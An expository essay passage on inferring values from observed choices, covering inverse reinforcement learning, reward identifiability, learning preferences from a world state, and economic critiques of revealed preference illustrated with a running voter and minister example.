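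Unlike voters, the minister can also reach the points in between. A minister who arms with probability ⅔ each year, and otherwise builds and then raises both, gets expected totals of (4.5, 2), halfway between A and B. The expected totals of all the policies fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. In any process with finitely many states and actions, the attainable totals form a *polytope*, a flat-sided figure whose corners all come from policies that don't randomize. A minister who tosses a fair coin for every decision gets (3,3) on average, which isn't optimal under any nonzero weights.

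*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, where each pair of a state and an action is a separate feature. A policy's total for a feature measures how often it takes that action in that state, with later steps counting less.

The menu of policies can be enormous. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five actions, there are 5⁴⁰⁰ policies that don't randomize, a number with 280 digits. Fortunately, the observer doesn't have to compare the demonstrated policy with each of them. A reward function r explains a complete policy if there is a number v(s) for every state, the value of being there, such that

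r(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the next state) ≤ v(s)

for every action a, with equality for the actions the policy takes. On the grid, this gives 2,000 inequalities. In the minister's case, building and then raising both budgets is worth 4w₁ + 4w₂ at the start and twice that once the ministry exists. The inequality for arming then reduces to w₁ ≤ 4w₂, and the one for raising aid alone to w₂ ≤ 4w₁, the same conditions as for the vote.

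### What one run of behaviour does not show

A policy includes instructions for states the chooser may never reach. Under two non-random policies, the minister arms every year, and these policies differ only in what the minister would do with an aid ministry. Since the minister never builds one, both produce the same record in office. If the minister instead builds an aid ministry and then raises both budgets, a single run passes through both states and shows the whole policy, provided the minister isn't choosing at random.

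*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimal behaviour leaves the rewards in unvisited states almost unconstrained, except that going there can't be worth more than the observed behaviour. Suppose the minister arms every year and gets a reward of 2.5 each time, for a total of 5. If building has a reward of b, and the better of the two options afterwards has a reward of c, then building is worth b + c. The observer can infer only that b + c is at most 5. So c could be 100 if b is −95 or lower, which would describe a minister who loves aid but dreads the reorganization.

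An observer who assumes that only defence and aid spending matter must give building a reward of zero, since it involves no spending, and can therefore rule out this minister. That conclusion follows from the observer's choice of features, not from the behaviour.

Choosers who make mistakes eventually reveal more. Under the logit rule, the chooser might take any available action in any state, so a long enough record covers every state they can reach and shows how often they take each action there. A short record gives only a rough estimate of those frequencies. One trip down a corridor with two doors shows which door the person took this time, but they might take the other on four trips out of ten.

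### What a complete policy leaves open

The *compatible reward set* contains all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Even if the observer knows the minister's whole policy, which is to build and then raise both budgets, and knows that it is optimal, the set still contains the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good, and every positive multiple of each of its members, as with the vote.

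Ng and Russell dealt with the zero reward by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a usable answer, but the behaviour is no better evidence for that reward than for the others that fit. Observers can exclude the zero reward if they know that the chooser takes every optimal action with some probability, because every action is optimal under a zero reward and a minister who chose this way would sometimes arm.

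*Potential shaping* creates less obvious alternatives. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward for going from state s to state s′ with

old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping never changes which policies are optimal. For example, suppose the minister's weights are (1,1) and the potential is 0 before the aid ministry exists and 20 afterwards.

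| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| arm | 2.5 | 2.5 + 0 − 0 = 2.5 |
| build | 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 |
| raise both | 8 | 8 + 10 − 20 = −2 |
| raise aid alone | 5 | 5 + 10 − 20 = −5 |

Arming every year is worth 5 under both reward functions. Building and then raising both is worth 8 under the original function. Under the shaped one, the first year is worth 10 and the remaining years are worth −1 − ½ − ¼ − … = −2, which also makes 8. Building and then raising aid alone is worth 5 under the original function and 10 − 5 = 5 under the shaped one. The totals match because the formula adds a potential on entering each state and subtracts it again one step later. Only the starting state's potential is left over, and it is the same for every policy.

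The two reward functions describe ministers with very different values. The original minister gets nothing out of founding a ministry and enjoys every year of balanced spending that follows, while the shaped minister loves founding ministries and dislikes every year afterwards. We could not work out which one is in office from anything either of them does in this country.

For an optimal policy, even shaping doesn't exhaust the possibilities. Lowering the reward for arming from 2.5 to −100 would not change the best policy either, because the minister already avoids arming. Skalse and colleagues characterize the full set of such changes. They also show that the observer learns more from someone who follows the logit rule with a known precision, because the frequency of each mistake reveals how costly the chooser thinks it is. The remaining ambiguity then consists of potential shaping and of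 moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. (If the observer doesn't know how the chooser turns rewards into actions, there are further degenerate explanations, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018.)

### Separating present from future rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found out what it would take to remove the rest of this ambiguity. They assume the chooser maximizes the reward plus λ times the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. The best policy is then a logit rule with precision 1/λ, applied to the long-run value of each action and not just its immediate reward. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, every reward function that produces this policy has the form

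f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, and each set of choices gives exactly one reward function. The minister's problem has two states with two actions each, so four rewards are unknown. The policy has only two independent probabilities, one per state, which leaves two numbers free.

The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and the discount factor affects how a chooser weighs the two. Suppose each of our two ministers has a twin with the same rewards but a discount factor of ¼. Arming every year is worth 3.33 to both twins. Building and then raising both is worth only 2.67 to the original minister's twin, who therefore arms. It is worth 9.33 to the shaped minister's twin, who builds because the reward for building comes immediately.

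Cao and colleagues prove that observing the policies for two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. "Sufficiently different" means that no state values, except the same value for every state, could account for both policies. In the minister's case, any two discount factors will do. The constant always remains unknown because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

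The theorem requires the observer to know two complete policies, λ, both discount factors and how actions change the state. If the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the policies come from two people, the observer also needs a reason to think both people want the same things.

### When the ambiguity does harm

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer wants to use the reward. Suppose the minister retires and a deputy takes over, using a reward function inferred from the minister's record. If the country and the discount factor stay the same, the deputy will build and then raise both budgets whether the inferred function is the original reward or the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues use the term *ambiguity tolerance* for how much ambiguity an application can have without affecting its outcome.

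Suppose parliament starts to block every attempt to create an aid ministry. A deputy with the original reward would get nothing from trying and would arm instead, but one who had learned a reward of 10 for the act of building would keep trying every year, for a total reward of 20.

This happens because the deputy has attached the reward to the attempt. If the reward of 10 is attached to the arrival of the ministry instead, a failed attempt earns nothing, and shaping remains harmless. But attempts always succeeded while the old minister was in office, so that minister's behaviour can't show which version is right. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for rewards that may depend on the next state: for any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment, some reward function produces them there and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.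 A learned reward may still work in the new environment, but the old behaviour can't guarantee that it will.

### Using the whole compatible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the compatible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set, much like the minimax-regret rule for the proxy vote. They call that worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task.

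For example, suppose the minister builds and then raises both budgets, and somebody asks how much more the minister values the totals (6,1) than (2,4). With weights that sum to 1, the difference is 7w₁ − 3, which can range from −1.6 to 2.6. The safest answer is the midpoint, 0.5, which can be wrong by at most 2.1, so the uninformativeness is 2.1. The same demonstration could be perfectly informative for another task, such as deciding what a deputy should do in the same country. Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm for comparing two policies and prove bounds on the data and computation it needs.

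The compatible set can also be hard to estimate, because in practice the observer has to learn both how the environment behaves and what the policy is from samples. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that no method can efficiently estimate the whole set when there are very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They instead measure a reward's compatibility by how far the demonstrated policy falls short of the best policy under that reward, rather than classifying the reward as compatible or not.

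If the demonstration has totals (4,4), the weights (0.6, 0.4) have a shortfall of 0. The weights (0.9, 0.1) have a shortfall of 0.5, because arming would score 4.5 instead of 4, and the weights (1,0) have a shortfall of 1. Lazzati and colleagues show that, in the linear case, the number of samples needed to estimate such shortfalls depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Without that structure, the number of samples grows with the square of the number of states. The old ambiguities remain, because the zero reward has a shortfall of 0 for every demonstration.

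Shortfalls are also useful when the demonstrator performs poorly. Kim and colleagues assume that the observer knows an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall under the true reward. If the minister may have fallen short by up to 0.5, and neither weight is negative, the range for w₁ widens from 0.2–0.8 to 0.1–0.9. Each additional demonstrator adds a constraint, which can shrink the set of remaining rewards but cannot enlarge it.

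Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrators, it is possible to identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. Together, the demonstrators must cover the relevant parts of the task, and the stated limit on each one's shortfall must be close to the true value. In one test, a grid had 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

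| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| intersecting the constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The standard maximum-entropy method, which resembles the logit rule, fits a single reward function to all the data. It tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their detours. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to judge sequences of arithmetic tool calls, using demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, Kim and colleagues' own method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

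The main difficulty is knowing what limits to set on how badly the demonstrator performs. If the observer sets them too tight, the constraint can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results. With a single demonstrator, no other constraints can make up for a generous limit.

### What a single state can reveal

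An observer may see only the results of behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot arriving in a room where Alice has been living. She tells it to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, although she could easily have broken it while walking around. The robot can infer that she probably took care not to break it, and that it should do the same.

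Here the observer lacks the actions as well as the policy, and has to consider every history that could have led to the present state:

P(state | w) = the sum of P(history | w) over all histories that end in that state.

Shah and colleagues assume that Alice followed a logit rule for a known number of steps. Their algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, searches for the weights w that make the observed state most probable, taking a prior into account.

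Suppose Alice would knock the vase over on half her walks across the room if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. After one walk, an intact vase is twice as probable if she cares as if she doesn't. After ten walks, it is 1,024 times as probable. But if the vase stands in a corner where she never goes, it survives either way, so its survival isn't evidence of what she wants.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds, where the robot combined the inferred reward with its instructions. They compared it with penalizing any change in the features, and with penalizing actions that make other states harder to reach.

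| What the robot should do | Simulating the past | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid a vase on its way | yes | yes | yes |
| avoid a vase and a moving toy train | yes | no | yes |
| pick apples without instructions | yes | no | no |
| keep the train in batteries without instructions | yes | no | no |
| avoid a vase that Alice never came near | no | yes | yes |

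The robot that was penalized for changes immediately broke the toy train to stop the train's position from changing. The robot that simulated the past inferred that the train's position reveals nothing about Alice's wishes, because the train moves by itself. In the apple test, this second robot inferred from just two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. In the battery test, it inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around, since one battery was gone and the train was running, which fit both explanations.

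The robot broke the last vase because it had been given Alice's starting point, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. When Shah and colleagues specified only that she could have started anywhere, the robot avoided the vase, because some of the routes she might have taken would have given her a chance to break it.

The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been working. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal fits what it sees. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates her interest in the apples, since she could have picked far more than two.

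These tests gave the robot a short list of relevant features and a perfect model of how the world works. Without such a model, the robot can badly misjudge what people want. If it didn't know that milk sours by itself, it might take a carton of sour milk as evidence that Alice likes it that way. Shah and colleagues point out that the method also can't detect people's preferences for things they did nothing to bring about, such as the oxygen in the air. In addition, a real home usually reflects the compromises of several people.

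In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated robots, where listing all possible histories is impossible. They trained neural networks to run the simulation backwards from the observed state, and another network to learn the features from separate data, because one state is too little to learn features from. If a network could learn any reward at all, it might simply reward being in exactly the observed state.

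The method of simulating the past learned to balance from one snapshot of a simulated two-legged runner balancing on its front leg. The snapshot included the speeds of the runner's joints. The learned behaviour was much the same as the original, though the runner sometimes fell over. A mid-jump snapshot was less informative, and the method needed 50 of them to match the jumping closely. For ordinary running, a much simpler approach that rewarded resemblance to the snapshot did better, scoring 6,466 on average from a single state, against 4,591 for simulating the past. A robot trained on the true reward scored 13,236.

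People make similar inferences from pictures. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, showed 200 participants snapshots of simple scenes, such as a figure standing beside a green key in a maze with several locked-up gems. The participants inferred which gem the figure was after, and a Bayesian model gave similar answers. The model allows for histories of any length and assumes that the snapshot could come from any moment along the way, whereas Shah and colleagues assumed that the observer sees the end of a history of known length. It needs only ten simulated paths per goal, compared with more than 300,000 for an earlier model, because it traces each path backwards and forwards from the observed position, so every path passes through that position. However, it must be given a list of the possible goals in advance.

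## The assumptions that link a choice to a value

The inference from the vote for B to the voter's values depends on five premises, most of which the earlier sections took for granted:

1. The voter considered all three parties.
2. The voter's beliefs about what each party would do match the observer's figures.
3. The voter sees the parties as the observer describes them, as increases in defence and aid spending and nothing else.
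4. The voter takes the option with the highest weighted sum.
5. The weights express what the voter values, or what is good for the voter.

If all five premises hold, both weights are positive, and the scaled weight on defence, w₁, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Each premise faces serious objections, and some of these objections weaken the conclusion far more than others.

### Whether the voter considered every party

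Someone using a search engine may look only at the first page of results and choose the best one there, even though a result on the second page would suit them better. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, use the marketing term *consideration set* for the options a person looks at. If the observer knows nothing about this set, no choice reveals a preference, because the person may have noticed only the option they chose.

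A voter who overlooks a party votes as if it weren't standing. Someone who had heard only of B would therefore choose it whatever their weights, and a voter who cared only about defence would also choose B if they had overlooked A.

Masatlioglu and colleagues recover some preferences by assuming that when a person overlooks an option, removing it doesn't change what else they look at. If the voter picks B from the full ballot but C after A withdraws, they must have noticed A, since the withdrawal of an overlooked party would have made no difference. They still chose B, so they prefer B to A. If the voter had considered every party both times, the two votes would contradict each other. The method can't recover preferences from choices that never conflict, because the person might be weighing every option or noticing only the one they take. A single choice has nothing to conflict with, so this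 method can't recover a preference from it.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that the observer knows the smallest number of options the chooser could have considered. If someone considers at least κ of n options, they miss at most n − κ better ones, so their choice is among their n − κ + 1 best. A voter who chose B after considering at least two of the three parties therefore ranks B first or second.

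This conclusion is much weaker than the previous one, because it rules out only the linear choosers who rank B last, all of whom dislike both kinds of spending. They make up 17% of all directions the weights could take, whereas a vote for B under full attention rules out 83%. If the observer already knows that the voter dislikes neither kind of spending, the vote rules out nobody, because B then never comes last. A vote for A would still be informative in that case, because A avoids last place only if w₁ is at least 0.5, which means defence counts at least as much as aid.

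Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Other studies of risky choices had reported levels of risk aversion that seem implausibly high. Once Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for unobserved differences in which deductibles households considered, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. But the choices of more than three in four households fit the model only if those households had not considered every deductible. Some may not have received a quote for every deductible, and others may have ruled out the high ones because they didn't have the cash to pay them.

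Eye-tracking and records of the web pages a shopper opened can also provide evidence about attention from outside the choice. The premise seems fairly safe for a ballot paper with three names, although a voter can see a party's name without knowing its pledges.

People can overlook features as well as options. Someone who votes for A may care a great deal about aid but never have looked at the aid pledges. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) models a chooser who attends to each attribute with some probability. A researcher can infer both those probabilities and the chooser's ranking on each attribute from how often each option is chosen when the choice involves only one attribute. An online shop might collect such data from customers who filter by price alone. We can't tell from one vote for A whether the voter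 doesn't care about aid or didn't look at the pledges.

### What the voter believed

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably mispredict what Sam does next. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) uses this example, from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, to show that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference. In Hausman's view, economists had turned a reasonable concern about testing their theories into a mistaken demand to avoid all mention of subjective states.

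Even a small doubt about the pledges can undo the inference from the vote. Suppose the voter is sure that B will keep its word, but thinks that A and C will each keep theirs with probability q and otherwise leave both budgets unchanged. With weights that add up to 1, B still scores 4, but A's expected score falls to 5qw₁ and C's to 5qw₂. The vote for B then implies that neither weight exceeds 0.8/q. If neither kind of spending is bad, the possible values of w₁ are as follows.

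| Probability q that A and C keep their pledges | Possible values of w₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 0.8 or less | 0 to 1 |

So even a voter who cares only about defence may choose B if they think there is at least a one-in-five chance that the other parties will break their promises. Beliefs about who can win have a similar effect. A defence-only voter who trusts A completely but thinks it has no chance of winning may vote for B to keep C out.

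The vote still rules out some combinations of weights and beliefs. A voter who cares only about defence, and who thinks A has a good chance of winning and is 95% likely to keep its pledge, does not vote for B. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) works out which combinations are ruled out when an analyst sees how often someone takes each action but not what they knew each time. One of its examples is a judge deciding on bail.

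Suppose a judge releases the 70% of defendants whose chance of reoffending seems to be below 40%. The judge's estimates average between 0 and 40% for the defendants released and between 40% and 100% for the rest. Before learning anything about a particular defendant, the judge must therefore put the chance of reoffending between 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 = 12% and 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58%. If the judge released only defendants whose chance seemed to be below 10%, the same release rate would imply a range of 3% to 37%.

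This reply works only if the analyst can fix either the utility function or the beliefs. Doval and colleagues point out that if both are free, the question is trivial, because some combination always makes the person indifferent between everything they did. A single vote doesn't even show how often the voter chooses each option. It shows only that the voter's weights and their beliefs on election day together made B at least as good as the alternatives.

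Some defenders of revealed preference treat beliefs as part of the circumstances, so that preferring falafel to kebab means choosing the falafel when one believes it is falafel. Following Francesco Guala, Beck objects that this brings back the psychological concepts the theory was meant to avoid. In practice, the observer can ask the voter what they expect each party to do, which is usually easier than asking how much aid they would trade for a given amount of defence.

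Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we could take the chooser's beliefs as given.

### How the voter sees the options

A guest at a party takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple. He likes apples better but thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind, so he would have taken an apple if there had been two. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) discuss this example of Amartya Sen's in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. The guest considered the whole tray and had no false beliefs about it, but an observer who sees only this tray and describes the options as "apple" and "pear" will wrongly conclude that he likes pears better.

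Someone who sees both trays will think the guest is inconsistent, since adding an apple shouldn't make a person who prefers pears switch to apples. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

A voter could behave like the guest. This voter wants as much defence spending as possible but thinks it disreputable to support the most hawkish party on the ballot, so they choose B over A. If a party offering (6,0) joined the ballot, the voter would switch to A.

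In a similar example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders fish when the menu lists only fish and steak. He orders steak instead when he hears that the restaurant also has frog's legs and snails, because in his experience only good restaurants serve those dishes, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this case from the guest's because we can describe the quality of a steak without mentioning the menu, but can't say that an apple is the last one without mentioning the tray. The extra dishes change the diner's beliefs about the steak, so information about the restaurant would explain his order, whereas the composition of the tray itself matters to the guest.

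The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of several apples" then count as different options, and the guest can consistently rank a pear between them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general version, in which the observer specifies which differences between menus don't matter to choosing each option. For the guest's apple, all trays with two or more apples are equivalent.

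If we count every difference between menus as relevant, though, no option ever appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict and any behaviour passes the consistency tests. The observer needs some way to decide which differences count, and this usually requires knowing something about the person's motives. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that describing options more fully does not answer Sen's point.

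A single vote passes most consistency tests anyway, so the observer's loss is information about the weights. Suppose we add "most hawkish party on the ballot" to the description of A and let the voter subtract a penalty n for it. If the weights add up to 1, B is at least as good as A when 5w₁ − n is at most 4, so w₁ can be as high as 0.8 + n/5. With a penalty of 1, even a voter who puts no weight on aid may choose B. The conclusion that both budgets matter therefore depends on leaving this feature out, much as it depended earlier on which budget figures the observer chose as features.

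Beck reports Thoma's rule for what to include in a description. It should match the person's beliefs and mention any feature they perceive whose presence or absence would change what they choose in some situation. Thoma's example is someone who normally drinks coffee but has tea before an important meeting to keep calm, so the description has to mention the meeting. The rule is sensible, but applying it to the voter requires knowing what they would do on other ballots.

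Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the example of someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order, ignores their contents, and takes the one on top. The observer wrongly concludes that this person preferred the first candidate. Rubinstein and Salant recommend recording whatever else is observable about a choice besides the menu and the option taken, such as the order in which the options appeared.

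### Whether the voter takes the best option

The order of the options matters especially if people don't compare them all. Under *satisficing*, a rule that Herbert Simon described in 1955, the chooser goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. If the ballot lists the parties alphabetically, a satisficer who votes for B found A unsatisfactory and B satisfactory. The vote shows nothing about C, because the voter stopped at B. An aid-only voter who is content with any increase of 3 or more would vote for B, although C offers more aid.

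In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that an observer cannot infer a person's decision rule from behaviour without further assumptions, however much data the observer has. They represent a person by a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a *planner*, a decision rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour, which is all the observer sees.

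| What the voter values | Scores of A, B and C | Decision rule that leads to B |
|---|---|---|
| more of both budgets, weights (1,1) | 5, 8, 5 | take the highest score |
| less of both budgets, weights (−1,−1) | −5, −8, −5 | take the lowest score |
| more defence only, weights (1,0) | 5, 4, 0 | take the second-highest score |
| nothing | 0, 0, 0 | vote for B whatever the scores |
| voting for B for its own sake | 0, 1, 0 | take the highest score |

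The fourth rule would produce a vote for B whatever the voter's values. The proof of their first theorem consists entirely of this observation, that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the behaviour. So if we know nothing about the decision rule, the vote for B rules out no values.

The theorem still applies if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity of rewards under a known decision rule, because observations in other environments can remove much of that ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever someone does to help the person, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

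Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as Friedman recommended, doesn't solve the problem either. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, and this takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
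2. Given a description of the behaviour, a few more lines of code produce a pair with no values and a planner that simply outputs the behaviour. A few lines also produce a pair that values doing exactly what the person does. These uninformative pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. Given any pair, adding two minus signs reverses both the values and the rule. The behaviour stays the same, and the new pair is almost as simple as the old one.
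4. A pair that matches our ordinary judgments about a person's values and mistakes is probably much more complex, because it has to specify those mistakes in detail.

As an example of such detail, they mention an experiment in which how much people would pay for various goods was influenced by the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of people's values and biases would have to include that difference.

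The fourth step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational and even change their own minds about it. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. Including running time in the measure of complexity does not help much. Requiring the planner and the values to be about equally complex would exclude the uninformative pairs but not the reversed one, where both parts are about as complex as in the original.

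The reversed pair is the most troubling, because both versions of the voter seem to have definite aims. If a friend casts the voter's proxy vote between (5,5) and (1,1), a voter with weights (1,1) wants the first and a voter with weights (−1,−1) wants the second. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, notes that when two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use for predicting. The friend can predict the voter's behaviour equally well with either set of weights, but has to know which set is right to vote as the voter wants.

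Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Observation and simplicity don't determine these judgments, so people must share further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. One might be that people are usually better at getting what they want than at avoiding it. This would exclude the reversed voter, and hardly anyone would dispute it, but we can't establish it by studying choices alone. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone whose happiness we can measure perfectly and who always does what makes them least happy. This person's choices are completely consistent, but the preference that fits those choices is the exact opposite of what the person wants.

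Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help identify their values. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may have wanted to win money and judged from the cards that she was ahead, or she may have wanted to flatter Bob by letting him win and judged from his confidence that he had the tens.

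In that situation, Alice's two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but she would reach her decision differently under each. One version of Alice estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below one half. Someone who could read her reasoning like a computer program could tell which version she was if they knew what the symbols stood for, but that would be hard to work out for a human brain. We could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that behaviour again requires assumptions about how she decides.

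Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman take a more practical approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They allow for particular biases, such as giving in to temptation, and infer the biases and the preferences together. If someone sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, an observer who assumes perfect planning has to conclude that the person wanted doughnuts and took an odd route. Their model also allows for the possibility that the person wanted the vegetarian meal and gave in on the way. This works because the list of possible decision rules is short and excludes pursuing the opposite of what one wants. The method therefore relies on normative assumptions too, but they are explicit, and psychological research can inform the list.

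With such a list, the vote for B becomes informative again, though less than before. Suppose half of all voters take the middle option, B, whatever their values, and the rest choose the option that best fits their values. If defence-only, balanced and aid-only voters are equally common, someone who votes for B has a 50% chance of being balanced, because half of the defence-only and aid-only voters also choose B. Without the bias, the chance would be 100%. Rare, purely random errors would lower it less, because they don't all favour B.

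### Whether the choice shows what is good for the voter

Even if the weights correctly describe how the voter decided, a positive weight on aid doesn't mean that more aid makes the voter better off. The money goes to people abroad, and the voter helps pay for it through taxes. They may support aid out of sympathy, or because they consider it a duty.

In a 1973 lecture, Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to distinguish choice from personal welfare. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If both follow a moral code against confessing, they act as if each cared about the other's sentence, though neither may care about it. Their choices reflect this code rather than what each would like for himself.

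Hausman avoids this difficulty by defining a preference broadly. According to Beck, he means a comparison of two options that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, including duties. People with correct beliefs then choose what they prefer, almost by definition, but this doesn't settle whether getting it is good for them. For the friend casting the proxy vote, the broad preference is probably the right guide, since the voter would want their sense of duty to count. A government that wants to know whether a policy makes people better off needs something narrower.

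Rubinstein and Salant also give a case where judging people's welfare requires knowing a preference that those people's choices could not reveal. Two players each pick a or b. Both players like it best if they both pick a, next best if they both pick b, and least if their picks differ. Their choices can show that each wants to match the other. But neither player chooses between "both a" and "both b", because neither controls what the other does. We need that comparison to say that they are stuck in a bad outcome when both pick b.

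In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed basing judgments of welfare on people's choices without first explaining those choices. Under their criterion, as Masatlioglu and colleagues describe it, y is better for a person than x if the person sometimes chooses y when x is available and never chooses x when y is available. If the only recorded choice is the vote for B, this criterion would rank B above both A and C.

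Masatlioglu and colleagues show how Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can go wrong, using the example of a supermarket with two aisles that hold two products each. A customer visits only the first aisle. She prefers t to x, x to z, and z to y. The supermarket always puts y and z in the first aisle when it has them, never puts x in the same aisle as y, and puts t in the first aisle only if there is room. So she never sees x when the supermarket has y, and she buys y when it has only those two. By the criterion, y is better for her than x, although she prefers x.

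The attention method described earlier gets the right answer from the same customer's purchases. She buys z when all four products are in stock, x when y has sold out, and t when z has sold out too. Removing y changed her purchase from z to x, so she must have seen y and preferred z. In the same way, removing z shows that she prefers x to z, and therefore to y. However, this takes three purchases and an assumption about attention. (Bernheim and Rangel do allow for cases in which we know that a person believed they were choosing from a different set of options.)

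Another response is to stop claiming that choices reveal anything beyond the choices themselves. On this descriptive reading, "she prefers coffee to tea" just summarizes what she chooses. Thoma, Christopher Clarke and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended versions of revealed preference theory. Thoma mentions several advantages of the descriptive reading: it keeps economics separate from psychology, doesn't depend on doubtful theories about how people decide, and applies to choosers who work in very different ways.

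Beck replies that economists can have these advantages while treating preferences as mental states, if they define those states by what they do rather than by how the brain produces them. He adds that a description of behaviour can't explain that behaviour, so if preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. He also returns to the person who drinks coffee except before important meetings. If we observe her only on ordinary days, "she always prefers coffee" fits everything we have seen, but it is wrong about how she decides and will lead us to expect her to drink coffee before a meeting.

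The last objection does not apply to the descriptive reading of the vote for B, because that reading makes no claim about the voter's welfare. But with only one choice on record, "this voter prefers B to A and C" means little more than that the voter chose B when A and C were available. Beck himself thinks that economic explanations of one person's single choice will always be worse than detailed psychological ones, and that economics does better with patterns across many choices. To predict how this voter would vote on a different ballot, an observer still has to assume something about what the voter noticed and believed, how they saw the parties and how they decided.

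## What better menus and further choices add

An observer who accepts the premises that link choices to values can learn more by offering a better menu or by watching the voter choose again. We can compare menus by how much a choice from each one reveals, usually measured in *bits*. An observation that narrows a set of equally likely possibilities to half provides one bit. Narrowing the set to a quarter provides two bits, and narrowing it to a share p provides −log₂ p bits.

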